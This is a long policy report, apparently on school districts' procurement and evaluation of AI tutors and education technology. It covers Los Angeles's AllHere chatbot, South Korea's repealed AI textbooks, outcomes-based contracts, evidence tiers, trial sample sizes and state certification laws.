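Los Angeles had paid about 48% of AllHere's fee one year into the five-year contract. The early payments may have been justified, since software usually costs more to build than to run, and officials insist that the district got what it paid for. But outsiders have had no good way to check. Keierleber and Moore's news site, The 74, asked for the invoices in September 2024, and seventeen months later a district paralegal wrote back to ask whether it still wanted them.

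Pearson is the clearer case of payment before delivery, since pupils had the iPads long before Pearson had finished the lessons. The district got some money back, but only by negotiating after it had little left to withhold. Under a milestone contract, the district would have paid for each course after it passed an acceptance test, and kept back perhaps a fifth of the price until classes had used the course for a term. Such contracts are harder on small companies, which need cash to pay programmers. A district could reasonably pay a startup for a finished prototype, as long as it doesn't pay for the final product at the same time.

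Outcomes-based contracting makes part of the price depend on what pupils achieve. The Southern Education Foundation, a nonprofit that helps districts write these contracts, advises tying at least 40% of the payment to results. The district also makes commitments, such as a minimum amount of time pupils will spend on the product. Otherwise a vendor could lose money because a school kept cancelling sessions, a fairly common problem in Tennessee.

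Paying companies by results has a poor early record. In 1969 the schools in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, hired a company to teach pupils who were behind and paid it according to their test gains. The lessons turned out to have included questions from the test. In 1970 and 1971 the federal Office of Economic Opportunity tried the idea with six companies in 18 districts, and the companies' pupils did little or no better than similar pupils in ordinary classes. The modern version, the outcomes-based contract, seems not to have had a trial on that scale, so there is little reason to expect it to raise scores. It also doesn't guarantee that a vendor will stay in business. FEV Tutor, which had such a contract with Ector County, Texas, closed suddenly in January 2025.

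It is also hard to work out how much a vendor deserves to be paid. Suppose a district pays a $20 bonus for every pupil who reaches a growth target, and 40% of pupils would have reached it without the product. With 1,000 pupils, the vendor collects $8,000 even if its product has no effect.

Comparing pupils with a randomly chosen group that doesn't have the product would solve that problem, but many of the payments would then depend on chance. With 500 pupils in each group, a real gain of 0.10 SD would be statistically significant only about a third of the time. Adjusting for pupils' earlier scores would improve those odds, but this kind of contract probably still suits a state or a very large district better than a small district.

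Small districts could pay for use instead, so that they don't buy licences nobody uses. Vendors might then try to increase minutes rather than learning. But paying only for pupils who use a tutor each month would have avoided most of the waste in the reading trials, where so many children never logged on. The most dependable benefit of all these contracts may be that a district has to decide what it wants the product to do before it signs.

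### The AI grader nobody on the board had noticed

San Diego's school board bought an AI product without knowing it. The tool, which suggests grades for pupils' writing, was part of a broader contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin. The board approved that contract in 2023, unanimously and without discussion, along with more than 70 other items, according to The Markup's *California’s Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals*. Members found out the following year, after high-school teacher Jen Roberts told a reporter that the tool saved her time and reduced burnout but sometimes gave pupils the wrong grade.

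Nobody with the authority to ask about the tool's errors had done so. It's hard to blame board members for not reading the details of more than 70 contracts in one meeting, and the tool may not have been a bad purchase, since Roberts found it useful and could overrule it. A district spokesman promised to tell the board more about such contracts in future, but that depends on staff noticing the AI themselves.

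Schools may not notice that they are getting AI, because vendors can add it to a product that a school already has. A routine update could add a chatbot to a reading program that a board approved in 2022. Alix Gallagher of Policy Analysis for California Education, a research centre at Stanford, called it "close to impossible" for districts and schools to keep up.

The vendor knows when it has added a feature, so it should be responsible for telling the district. A contract could require the vendor to list every AI feature in the product, describe what each one does with pupils' data, and leave new ones switched off until the district agrees in writing. The same clause could cover changes to the model behind an AI tutor. Requiring a vote on every model update would leave the district with an outdated tutor, so notice and a right to refuse are probably enough for those updates.

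### When the buyer is also the promoter

Carvalho told the audience at Ed's launch, "We know it will succeed." A leader who has said that in front of the governor will find it embarrassing to announce three months later that hardly anyone uses the product, and the leader's staff will find it even harder to say so. This can delay bad news even when no one is dishonest.

Outside evaluation is the best protection. The Los Angeles school board insisted on an evaluator for the iPads, which is why the public knows that one classroom was using the Pearson lessons. Ed had no such evaluator. In July 2024, Carvalho promised a task force that would explain within about three months what had gone wrong. By March 2026, it had published nothing. A contract for an AI tutor should name an evaluator from the start, require that evaluator to report to the board on a fixed date, and bar the vendor from blocking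 publication.

Districts should also know when somebody close to their leaders stands to earn a commission on a sale. Such commissions are normal, but they can be large. The consultant in the AllHere deal said the company owed her $630,000, about a tenth of the contract, for helping to close it (Ding and Watson, 2026, *2 years after $3 million deal with bankrupt chatbot firm*). The company disputed her claim. US federal contracts have long barred vendors from paying outsiders a fee that depends on winning the contract, with an exception for genuine employees and established sales agencies. School districts could copy that clause, require bidders to disclose everyone they pay to win the work, and ban gifts and paid travel while bidding is open. A district should be able to cancel the contract if the disclosure proves false.

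Staff below the superintendent also need watching. Education Week (2026) reported that in an unrelated Los Angeles case, prosecutors and the district allege that an employee with undisclosed ties to a technology firm gave it her highest score in a competition for new work. The district found out only because a former employee who had joined the firm mentioned it at a conference. In Florida, an inspector general concluded that Broward County schools staff had misled their board over a laptop purchase and tried to steer business to a private company, though without misconduct or gross mismanagement (Gillespie (2026), *OIG says Broward Schools staff misled board on purchase of laptops*). Boards depend heavily on what staff tell them, so steering would be harder if several people scored the bids separately and the board could see all the scores.

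### Was the criticism of Los Angeles overblown?

*Los Angeles Unified and AI*, a blog post from the summer of 2024, argues that the press was much too hard on the district. It says that everyone tells schools to be more innovative, that innovation involves some failures, and that technology investors expect most of their bets to fail. Critics who wanted Los Angeles to go slower had cited as a model a Georgia Tech chatbot that reached about 2% of the university's classes in eight years. At that pace, it would take 400 years to reach them all. The post also notes that the district never paid the full $6 million, and that no contract can completely protect a buyer from a company that doesn't do its job.

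The district spent $3 million on Ed, less than $6 for each of the 540,000 pupils it was meant to serve. The iPads had cost about twenty times as much by the time the district gave up on the Apple contract. Ed failed mostly because the startup behind it failed, which is very weak evidence about whether AI can help children learn. A district would be wrong to avoid AI altogether because of it.

The comparison with investors is weaker. An investor backs dozens of companies and expects one big success to pay for the rest. Los Angeles backed one company and had no share in the profits if it did well. It also put pupils' records at risk, which investors don't do. A slower plan needn't have taken 400 years. The district could have tried Ed in ten schools for one school year, doing a single job, and AllHere would have run out of money before Ed reached most of the district.

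The post, published before the indictment, cited AllHere's awards and its founder's background in education as good signs. That was a reasonable view at the time, and Los Angeles may well have reasoned the same way. This is a good reason to put the checks in the contract, where they apply even to companies that everybody trusts.

Investors also expect to learn from a failure. But when The Markup asked how well Ed had performed and how many pupils and parents had used it, the district's spokesperson refused to answer.

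## Why did South Korea's AI textbooks lose their official status?

South Korea's National Assembly voted on August 4, 2025 to remove the AI textbooks' official status, two months after a president who had promised to scrap the policy took office. The textbooks were struggling well before that, as only about a third of schools had chosen them and most pupils in those schools had never logged in. The education ministry had far more money and authority than the Los Angeles school district, so it could have tested the software before requiring it, but it announced a compulsory national launch first.

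### What the textbooks did

The Ministry of Education's *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안* (2023), the plan that launched the project, lists ten core functions that every AI textbook had to include. The software would test what each pupil knew, recommend a path through the course and adjust the exercises, giving similar or easier questions to pupils who got one wrong. Teachers would get a dashboard of each pupil's progress and could rearrange the material or add their own. An "AI tutor" would offer step-by-step hints and answer questions.

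Only the AI tutor in the textbooks resembles the products in the recent trials, while the rest of the software is closer to older systems such as Cognitive Tutor. The ministry also barred publishers from sending pupils' data abroad for processing, which would have made it hard to pass pupils' messages to an American company's model. The project is therefore weak evidence about whether talking to an LLM helps pupils learn, but much better evidence about what happens when a government requires every school to use new teaching software.

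The ministry justified the plan partly by citing Benjamin Bloom's 1984 essay on one-to-one tutoring. It also acknowledged that pupils rarely used the digital textbooks schools already had. In 2022, the share of pupils who had opened them was 13.1% in grades 3 to 6, 15.2% in middle schools and 8.7% in high schools. The ministry thought this was partly because the digital versions differed little from the printed ones and gave every pupil the same content. It expected AI to solve both problems.

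### From announcement to repeal

The education minister, Lee Joo-ho, announced the plan on June 8, 2023. Pupils in grades 3 and 4 and in the first year of middle and high school would start using AI textbooks for mathematics, English and computer science in March 2025. Other grades and subjects would follow by 2028.

The ministry planned to change the legal definition of a textbook to include the software. Its draft added "digital textbooks" that use AI to match learning to each pupil's ability and level. The definition was in a presidential decree, so the ministry could change it without a National Assembly vote. Textbook status mattered because every school has to adopt official textbooks and the state pays for them. Principals decide whether to use other educational materials, which the state's free-education funding doesn't cover, as The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Education Postpones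 Full Introduction of AI Textbooks by One Year* explains.

The ministry budgeted $760 million over three years to train teachers, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea*. It had planned to train every teacher of the first subjects by the end of 2024. That December, 98.5% of the 2,626 teachers who answered a union survey said the training so far was insufficient, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down on AI education*. The union opposed the textbooks, so its respondents were probably more critical than most teachers, but a figure that high would be very unlikely if teachers had been well prepared.

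Parents had objected months earlier. A petition against the textbooks collected 56,505 signatures in May and June 2024, and its organisers asked for research on children's overall development as well as their learning. In November the teachers' union and a group called Political Mamas took legal action against the minister, alleging abuse of authority. Regional education chiefs had also asked for a slower rollout. The ministry dropped its plans for AI textbooks in Korean and home economics and delayed social studies and science until 2027, but kept the March start for the first subjects.

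President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had championed the project, declared martial law in December 2024, and the Assembly impeached him. The opposition-controlled Assembly also passed a bill to reclassify the textbooks, but the acting president vetoed it. In January 2025 the ministry backed down and, for one year, let schools decide whether to use the textbooks.

The textbooks reached classrooms in March. Yoon was out of office by April, and Lee Jae-myung won the election that followed. In August, the Assembly passed a law that limits textbooks to printed books and e-books and excludes "learning support software using intelligent information technology" (Choi, 2025, *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*). Schools could still use the products, but without the funding that came with textbook status.

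### How many schools and pupils used them

South Korea's state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, checked the login records of schools that had chosen the textbooks. The Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection* summarises the auditor's December 2025 report.

| Period in 2025 | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | Schools that had finished the adoption process | 17.2% |
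| February 17 | Schools that had chosen an AI textbook or planned to | 32.3% |
| March to July | Schools signed up | 37% |
| March to May | Pupils in participating schools who used one on ten or more days | 8.1% |
| March to May | Pupils in participating schools who never logged in | 60% |
| From September | Schools signed up | 19% |

In the third of schools that took part, 40% of pupils logged in at least once. If those schools were about the same size as the others, that is about 13% of all pupils in the relevant grades, roughly the same share as had opened the old digital textbooks in 2022. The comparison is rough, because the auditors looked at only three months and counted each subject separately. Still, there is little sign that AI had solved the problem the ministry described in its plan.

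Adoption varied widely between regions. In Daegu, 98% of schools (458 of 466) had chosen an AI textbook or planned to, compared with 8% in Sejong, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Education*. Gangwon had the second-highest rate, at 49%. Even in Daegu, only half of schools had completed the adoption process by mid-February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Less than Half a Month Before School Starts, 17% of Schools Nationwide*.

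The Friedrich Naumann Foundation links these regional differences in adoption to party politics. Yoon had won 75% of the vote in Daegu, and adoption was low in liberal areas such as South Jeolla. But only 10% of schools signed up in South Gyeongsang, which also voted for Yoon. The local superintendent may have mattered more. Daegu's superintendent, Kang Eun-hee, had promoted the textbooks as the start of a revolution in classroom teaching, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Daegu Office of Education to Introduce AI Digital Textbooks* (2024).

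Schools may also have felt some pressure to adopt the textbooks. In late February the teachers' union accused the ministry of planning to cut special grants to regions where fewer than 15% of schools had adopted them. The superintendent in Gwangju said the cuts would halve the grant for staff who help with technology in class. The Asia Business Daily's *If AI Textbook Adoption Rate Is Low, Special Support Cut?* reported that the ministry denied cutting grants across the board and said it would send more of these staff to regions with more demand. That is a sensible way to allocate support staff, but it would also have rewarded regions for adopting the textbooks.

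### What teachers and pupils reported

Before anyone could use an AI textbook, schools had to register it in a national computer system, enter class timetables and update pupils' records. The Korea Herald reported that this might delay classes by a week or two at the start of term. Ko Ho-dam, a high-school pupil on Jeju Island, told Rest of World that technical problems had held up all the classes that used the textbooks. Ko also found it hard to concentrate while working alone on a laptop, and said the lessons weren't at the right level.

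Pupils, teachers and parents complained that the AI textbooks contained factual errors, created extra work and increased screen time. Lee Hyun-joon, a mathematics teacher, said it was hard to keep track of pupils' progress during lessons, which the textbooks' dashboards were meant to make easier. But Kim Cha-myung, who teaches in a primary school near Seoul, said the textbooks saved time and helped struggling pupils. Pupils there liked earning hearts for good work and customising their avatars. Kim still thought the programme had been rushed.

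The auditors surveyed 513 English and mathematics teachers in July 2025. Of these, 85.5% had never used the textbooks or had stopped, and only 5.4% in high schools were still using them. The most common reason, cited by 53%, was that the textbooks were just digital copies of the printed books and offered no great benefit.

A survey by the publishers and their trade association was more favourable. More than 75% of teachers who actively used the textbooks found them useful, compared with fewer than half of non-users (Choi, 2025, *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"*). The publishers concluded that many critics had never tried the product. That may be partly true, but teachers who tried it and disliked it would have stopped using it, leaving mostly satisfied teachers among the active users. Even a fair survey of teachers couldn't have determined whether pupils learned more,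 as the American federal study of 16 products showed.

### Haste, opposition or a new president?

The change of government best explains why the law passed when it did. The Democratic Party already had enough votes to pass it in 2024, but couldn't get past a veto until it also held the presidency. The law seems to have reduced use, since the share of schools taking part roughly halved between the two semesters.

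However, national politics can't explain why so few pupils were using the textbooks in spring 2025, when they still had official status and the ministry was still promoting them. The largest fall in adoption had already happened, after the ministry let schools choose in January and two-thirds stayed out. Politics may have contributed even then, because the ministry made that concession under pressure from the Assembly, and a principal who had followed the dispute over the vetoed bill had good reason to wait.

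The short timetable accounts for many of the technical faults. Kang Kyung-sook, an opposition lawmaker, told parliament that a printed textbook normally takes 18 months to develop, nine months to review and six to prepare for schools. AI textbooks, which are more complicated, got 12, three and three months, a total of 18 instead of 33. Publishers also started work without the main technical standards, which the ministry supplied about four months after its official call for textbooks. The auditors found that this delay forced publishers to redesign their systems.

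The ministry had planned for teachers to test the textbooks in schools for about six months before the launch. But it didn't announce which products had passed its review until the end of November 2024, three months late, and then had to negotiate prices. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbook Pilot Operation Date Changed Three Times* reports that a month-long trial planned for January shrank to the last two weeks of February. Teachers could use the trial to try the software and prepare lessons, but it ended just before the school year began, so the publishers had almost no time to fix any problems teachers found.

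A later launch would probably have avoided most of the login problems, but it might not have won over the teachers who saw no advantage over the printed book. Some of them might have told the ministry so in 2023 if it had asked. According to the auditors, the ministry decided on the 2025 launch in seven internal meetings. It held 22 more meetings and forums in 2023, but didn't ask pupils, parents or teachers whether the textbooks should be introduced, when, or whether they should be compulsory.

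Better consultation wouldn't have guaranteed agreement, because the parents who signed the petition were worried about screens in general. But the ministry had no evidence to show them that the textbooks improved learning. The World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms* had praised South Korea for trying out prototypes in selected schools before the full launch, but the auditors concluded that the ministry had gone ahead without a pilot.

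The opposition was right that nobody had shown the textbooks to be effective. That doesn't mean they were ineffective, but usage was so low that even a careful comparison of test scores in 2025 would have shown little. Haste and the lack of an obvious benefit probably explain most of the low use, and the new government explains why the law that removed their official status passed. Strong trial results might have persuaded more schools to join and made the law harder to pass.

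### The publishers' case

The publishers argue that the government persuaded them to invest and then took away their market. In October 2023 the ministry told them that every school would have to adopt the textbooks. They say they spent about 800 billion won ($567 million) in total. Developing material for a single subject reportedly cost around 3 billion won.

Such an investment made sense only if use was compulsory. The agreed price was 29,750 to 57,500 won per textbook. A publisher charging 40,000 won needed 75,000 subscriptions to recover 3 billion won, excluding running costs. Each grade has about 400,000 pupils. If ten publishers shared them equally, each would have 40,000 customers a year and break even in just under two years. If only a third of pupils subscribed, breaking even would take more than five years.

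Several publishers went to court over the year of voluntary use in April 2025, and in November they filed a constitutional complaint against the new law. They say the law was disproportionate and broke the principle that people should be able to rely on the state's commitments. Because a ruling could take years, more than ten publishers filed a separate suit in Seoul on June 23, 2026, for damages of about 200 billion won ($129 million), according to Herald Business' *Publishers sue state over AI textbook reversal* (2026). Chunjae Education, reportedly one of the publishers that lost the most, was preparing its own suit.

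The publishers have a reasonable complaint. They had to finish their products before the Assembly first voted to reclassify them, so they couldn't have avoided the cost by watching politics more closely. The ministry's late technical standards also made the work harder. But the size of the damages is harder to justify. Two-thirds of schools had declined the textbooks before the law changed, and most teachers in the auditors' survey weren't using them. A court that compensated publishers only for losses caused by the law would have to estimate how many schools would have kept paying without it. The publishers would presumably reply that the voluntary year was already a broken promise.

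### Making an untested product compulsory

A national mandate gives companies a market large enough to justify the development costs, and it gives poor and remote schools the same products as rich ones. Lee Joo-ho warned that uneven adoption would widen the gaps between pupils, and one aim of the project was to help families who couldn't afford private tutoring. But the case for equal access depends on the textbooks helping pupils learn. The ministry hadn't established that they did, so it isn't clear that pupils in Sejong lost anything by not having them.

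When a product is compulsory, it is also hard to tell whether anyone wants it. Publishers had to meet the ministry's list of required functions first, and teachers could choose only among products that did. Schools could not refuse the textbooks until January 2025, after the preparation money had been spent. According to the auditors, public spending on preparations from 2023 to 2025 was 1.41 trillion won, roughly $1 billion. The ministry expected subscriptions to cost another 2.8 trillion won from 2025 to 2028, and it told the regional education offices that they would have to pay for them, though it had not consulted the offices first.

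The auditors asked the ministry to test any new type of textbook in a pilot, settle the technical standards before inviting publishers to apply, and agree on funding with the regions. The pilot would have helped most. A year in a few dozen schools would have exposed the login problems and the teachers' lack of interest while the ministry could still change the design or stop. It would also have delayed the publishers' income, so the government might have had to pay for some of the early development itself, but that would still have cost far less than preparing every school.

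Other countries have been more cautious about giving AI the status of a textbook. In 2026 Japan's education ministry, MEXT, proposed allowing official textbooks to include only interactive functions whose results the publisher can reliably explain and government reviewers can check. An LLM that writes a new answer for every pupil would have difficulty meeting this standard. Singapore introduced technology in its schools through a series of national plans from 1997 to 2020, according to AICET's *When Technology Becomes the Goal Instead of a Tool* (2025). AI is changing too quickly for a ministry to wait 23 years, but a ministry could still take much longer than the 21 months South Korea allowed from announcement to launch.

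A second attempt in South Korea now looks harder. 박 (2026), in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*, reported in late November that the government had no new programme to support educational technology and that several of the publishers had cut developers and hiring. In the first nine months of 2026, Visang Education spent 37% less on research than a year earlier and i-Scream Media spent 66% less, although sales and profits rose at both. Some of that drop is natural after a large project ends. But these companies would have to build a better version, and they have good reason to doubt the next promise that schools will buy it.

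## What evidence should a school ask for before it adopts an AI tutor?

A school should ask for a randomised trial in schools like its own, with results that include every pupil who had access to the tutor and tests that all pupils took without its help. Few AI tutors have such a trial. The next best evidence is good trial evidence for the tutor's teaching method, along with recent checks on the version now on sale and data on how many pupils with access use it. American rules often let a vendor offer much less. A district usually can't provide the missing evidence with its own pilot, because the gains from good school software are too small to detect in a few schools.

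### The four federal tiers

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 (ESSA), the main federal law on schools, sorts evidence for a product or practice into four tiers. The criteria below follow summaries from the American Institutes for Research (*Every Student Succeeds Act Evidence Requirements Across Federal Programs*, 2019) and the Kentucky Department of Education.

| Tier | Kind of study | Result it must show |
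|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong | A well-run experiment, such as a randomised trial | A significant favourable effect, with no overriding negative effects in other causal studies |
| 2. Moderate | A comparison of similar groups without random assignment | The same |
| 3. Promising | A correlational study that adjusts for differences between users and non-users | A significant positive effect |
| 4. Demonstrates a rationale | None yet, but a study planned or under way | None |

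Even Tier 1 sets no minimum gain. One good trial can be enough, so RAND's second-year result for Cognitive Tutor in high schools would seem to qualify, although the first-year estimate was slightly negative. Tier 3 accepts correlational studies, roughly like the Arizona study of Goblins.

Tier 4 is much weaker. According to the California Department of Education, it requires a well-defined logic model, some supporting research and an effort under way to find out whether the practice works. A logic model outlines how a product should lead to results. For an AI tutor, it might be that immediate feedback helps pupils correct their mistakes, which raises their scores. A vendor could write such a model, cite research on human tutoring, arrange a study and truthfully advertise that its tutor meets ESSA Tier 4 before any pupil has used it. The supporting research could include Benjamin Bloom's 1984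 essay, which both inBloom and South Korea's education ministry cited.

Such a tier is useful because researchers can't test a new product until some schools agree to use it. A plausible rationale is a fair basis for asking schools to try a product, but a poor one for buying licences for a whole district. When a vendor calls its product "evidence-based", a school should ask which tier the vendor means and read the study, if there is one.

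According to California's summary, only federal school-improvement money requires evidence from Tiers 1 to 3, while other programmes under ESSA's first four titles can rely on Tier 4. The tiers don't govern what a district buys with its own money. *Screen Time Concerns Lead to Backlash Against Edtech Vetting Process* (Coffey, 2026) reports that most districts leave the choice to school boards, administrators and IT staff, who often rely on the vendor's own data.

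### Where to look up a study

A district can check a vendor's claims in the What Works Clearinghouse, a free database whose reviewers judge whether studies of school programmes used sound methods. The Institute of Education Sciences, the US Department of Education's research arm, set it up in 2002.

According to Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts* (2025), the Trump administration cancelled many of the institute's contracts in February 2025, and people familiar with them said the clearinghouse was on the list. The department later agreed to pay for running the clearinghouse's website but not for new content, KQED reported. Reviews have since resumed, with 271 completed between October and February, according to a notice in Education Research Report's *What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) new study reviews* (2026).

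The wider institute is recovering more slowly. It appears to have awarded only one competitive grant in 2025. Education Week (2026) counted eleven new grants in the summer of 2026, six on statewide policies and five on research methods. The administration also commissioned a plan to overhaul the institute, but Mahnken wrote in March that it was unclear whether officials would follow it (*A Year After Deep Cuts*, 2026).

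A school considering an AI tutor may well find no review of it, because reviews depend on studies and American schools have hosted few good trials of AI tutors. The vendor should have to explain why there is no review, though the lack of one isn't evidence that the tutor fails.

England's Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that began in 2011 with £125 million from the government, pays for trials of teaching approaches. Independent evaluators run the trials, and the EEF publishes the results even when they are disappointing. Its free toolkit rates approaches such as one-to-one tuition on cost, strength of evidence and average gain in months of progress. The toolkit doesn't rate individual products, so it can help a school decide whether tutoring is a good use of money but not whether a particular AI tutor works.

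Schools should also be careful with "months of progress", because organisations convert effect sizes into months differently. The EEF counts a gain of 0.11 standard deviations as two months, while Accelerate counted it as about three. A vendor who quotes months should be able to give the effect size too.

### How many schools does a trial need?

Suppose several districts use a lottery to give an AI tutor to 20 of 40 schools, then test 60 pupils in each school. Even with 2,400 pupils, the smallest gain the trial could reliably detect would be about 0.25 standard deviations, which is larger than the gains most American school software has produced. These figures are illustrative, and the exact threshold depends on the schools and the test.

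"Reliably" means with 80% power. If the tutor really raised scores by 0.25 SD and researchers ran the same trial many times, 80% of the trials would produce a statistically significant result.

The main difficulty is that pupils in the same school resemble each other, because they share teachers, a timetable and usually a neighbourhood. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. A value of 0.15 means that 15% of the variance in scores (the square of the standard deviation) is between schools and 85% is between pupils in the same school. Researchers can reduce both parts by adjusting for pupils' scores from before the trial. If those earlier scores explain half of each part, 7.5% of the original variance remains between schools and 42.5% within them.

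Averaging over 60 pupils shrinks the variance between pupils within a school to 0.425 ÷ 60, or about 0.007. It doesn't reduce the variance between schools, so each school's average still has a total variance of about 0.082. The difference between two groups of 20 schools then has a variance of 2 × 0.082 ÷ 20, or 0.0082. Its square root, the standard error, is about 0.09 SD, which is roughly how far chance alone tends to move the result. For 80% power, the true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8 × 0.09 = 0.25 SD.

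Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from differences between schools, so testing 600 pupils in each school instead of 60 would lower the smallest gain the study could detect only from 0.25 to 0.24 standard deviations.

| Who enters the lottery | Pupils tested | Smallest gain reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 schools | 600 | More than 0.5 SD |
| 40 schools | 2,400 | About 0.25 SD |
| A little over 200 schools | About 12,800 | 0.11 SD |
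| Individual pupils | About 1,300 | 0.11 SD |

A gain of 0.11 SD, about what Zearn achieved in its second year in Texas, would be well worth having at a low price. The 40-school trial would detect a gain of that size less than a quarter of the time, because its estimate would have to be at least 0.18 SD to be statistically significant. Small trials that find a gain therefore usually overestimate it, and failing to find one is only weak evidence that the product doesn't work. A gain of 0.11 SD is also larger than the average effect of 0.06 SD that Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis found in 2019 across 141 large trials from the EEF and its American counterpart.

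A trial costs far less when the lottery is held among pupils instead of schools, because each school then has pupils in both groups and differences between schools largely cancel out. The Delhi and Nigerian programmes used lotteries like this to assign places in after-school sessions. This is harder when a teacher builds the whole lesson around the AI, because half the class can't take part in a different lesson. A lottery among classes in the same school, as in Sierra Leone, is a reasonable compromise.

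Low use makes a tutor's effect harder to detect. If only half of the pupils with access use a tutor, the average gain halves and the trial needs four times as many pupils. Around 15% of pupils with access to Khanmigo engaged with it. If a tutor raised scores by 0.11 standard deviations for 15% of pupils and did nothing for the rest, researchers would need about 58,000 pupils to detect the average effect, even if they assigned access to individual pupils at random. A district should therefore use its pilot to check whether pupils use a tutor before anyone pays for a trial of whether they learn from it.

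### When the model changes before the trial ends

Vendors can fairly object that trials are too slow. Recruiting schools, teaching for a year and analysing the results can easily take two years or more, and in that time a vendor may replace the model behind its tutor several times. If schools accepted only evidence about the exact version on sale, they could never buy an AI tutor.

But much of what a trial tests doesn't depend on the model. In the Turkish experiment, both chatbots ran on GPT-4, so the difference in pupils' later scores came from how the researchers had set them up. Decisions about when the tutor steps in, what it holds back and what the teacher does before and after can stay the same through several changes of model. A good trial of those decisions is still useful evidence if the vendor has kept to them, though the vendor has to check that the new model follows the instructions.

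Those checks can be quick. A vendor could keep a few hundred mistakes made by real pupils, run each new model on them before switching, and have teachers mark the replies for errors and for giving away the answer. A school could ask to see the latest results and their date. These results wouldn't show that pupils learn more, but they could reveal that a new model has started doing pupils' work for them.

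Khan Academy goes further and experiments on its live product. Between October 2025 and April 2026 it ran about 20 tests covering more than 15 million tutoring conversations. Each test compared a changed version of Khanmigo with the existing one. The main measure of learning was whether a pupil, after getting help, correctly answered the next problem on the same skill without help. Staff also checked for side effects, such as mathematical errors and answers given away too early. They adopted a change if no side effect had got worse and their software estimated a greater than 95% chance that the change was an improvement.

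In one test, staff replaced the model that checks Khanmigo's arithmetic with a faster one. Over 12 days and 1.35 million conversations, replies came 0.3 seconds sooner and accuracy held steady. In another test, staff told the arithmetic checker to look only at the work a pupil had already done, rather than also solving the rest of the problem. Khanmigo then gave the answer away half as many times.

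Giving Khanmigo a summary of the pupil's recent right and wrong answers improved results on the next problem by 3.4%, and offering a short review of earlier skills the pupil hadn't mastered improved them by 2.7%. Both changes gave the tutor more of the pupil's record, which is a problem for a district that wants vendors to use as little data as possible. Adding examples of different problem types to Khanmigo's instructions had no effect. Supplying the full log of the session also had no effect until staff put it in plain text and included the previous day's conversations, and the gain they then reported was in how actively pupils took part.

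Few vendors publish their failures like this. Still, the tests can't replace a trial. They compare one version of Khanmigo with another, so they don't show whether pupils would have done as well with no tutor. They also measure success on the next problem, minutes later, and a pupil may have forgotten the method by the summer. Under the 95% rule, about one in 20 changes that do nothing would also pass by luck.

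A school can reasonably ask a vendor for results from both a large, slow trial and a series of quick tests. The trial shows whether the general design teaches anything over a term or a year, and the quick tests show whether the vendor has kept it working since.

### Experiments a school can run itself

Justin Reich, who directs the Teaching Systems Lab at MIT, doesn't think schools can wait for researchers to settle the matter. In a 2025 essay for The Conversation, he recalled that for about two decades teachers had, in good faith, given pupils checklists for judging websites by such things as their domain name and how professional they looked. Researchers who later watched expert fact-checkers at work found that they used a better method, which was to leave the page and look up what other sources said about it. Reich argues that early advice about AI could be just as wrong, so schools should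 treat what they do now as an experiment and collect their own evidence. For instance, a science department could compare this year's lab reports with ones from before ChatGPT.

One school has too few pupils to measure a gain of 0.11 SD, as the sample-size figures show, and comparing this year's pupils with last year's could mislead because one group may have been stronger. But some differences are large enough to see without a big trial. In the reading-tutor study, children working alone at one school used the program nearly six times as much as those at another in the same district. A school that tried two ways of running the sessions could probably tell within a month which one got children to open the program.

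A school can also check whether pupils can do the work without the tutor. Two weeks after a topic, a teacher could give a short quiz on paper, without devices, and compare the results with pupils' scores when they had the AI. A drop from nine out of ten with the tutor to four without it would clearly be a problem, but it wouldn't prove that the tutor was the cause, because pupils forget things after ordinary lessons too. To test that, the teacher could give two classes the tutor for one topic and not the next, and do the reverse in two other classes.

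A school that follows Reich's approach risks accepting favourable results too readily. A teacher who has put effort into a new method will want it to have worked, and a keen head may report a lucky result to the board. The school can reduce this risk, at no expense, by writing down beforehand what would count as failure.

### Who should check the products?

Three states took up this question in 2026, and none of them ended up certifying that any product helps pupils learn.

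| State | First proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | The Secretary of State certifies products before schools can use them | Vendors register and attest that they obey privacy laws, from January 2027 |
| Maryland | The education department certifies AI tools with a university's help | The department writes a rubric, and districts do the checking |
| Utah | A study of software in schools | The state board publishes guidance before July 2027 |

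Vermont's bill, H.650, was originally the most ambitious. The original text, in Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to educational technology products* (2026), would have barred schools from using any uncertified student-facing product from July 2027. The Secretary of State would have considered whether the product followed state curriculum standards, what advantages it had over non-digital methods and whether it used AI. The text didn't mention trials. It would also have banned certified products from collecting "behavioral, interactional" data about a pupil, a condition that an AI tutor that stores its conversations probably couldn't have met.

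The Vermont House replaced certification with registration and a report on how the state might certify products later. The Senate then added and later removed a two-year moratorium on AI chatbots in schools, according to *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*, an account by the Vermont law firm DRM. The surviving part went into a broader privacy bill, which the governor signed on June 16. That law (Vermont General Assembly, 2026) requires each vendor to name its products, link to their privacy policies, list the schools that pay for them and attest that the products comply with state and federal privacy law. Parents will be able to learn more about what schools use, but vendors still vouch for their own products.

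The software industry had opposed H.650 from the start. In a letter for the Software and Information Industry Association, Wilson (2026) called certification a form of pre-market approval that would slow classroom innovation. Wilson also argued that the Secretary of State's office might lack the resources to evaluate thousands of fast-changing tools, and that the definitions were loose enough to cover cloud storage.

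Wilson also wrote that school software already works, citing RAND's study of algebra software and the Maine trial of ASSISTments. Both are good studies, but neither tested an AI tutor. Wilson also claimed that programs like the one RAND tested can double a year's learning, which fits only the second-year result in high schools. If an industry body chooses its evidence this selectively in a letter to legislators, vendors may do the same in sales pitches, and a district with one IT director will need help evaluating them.

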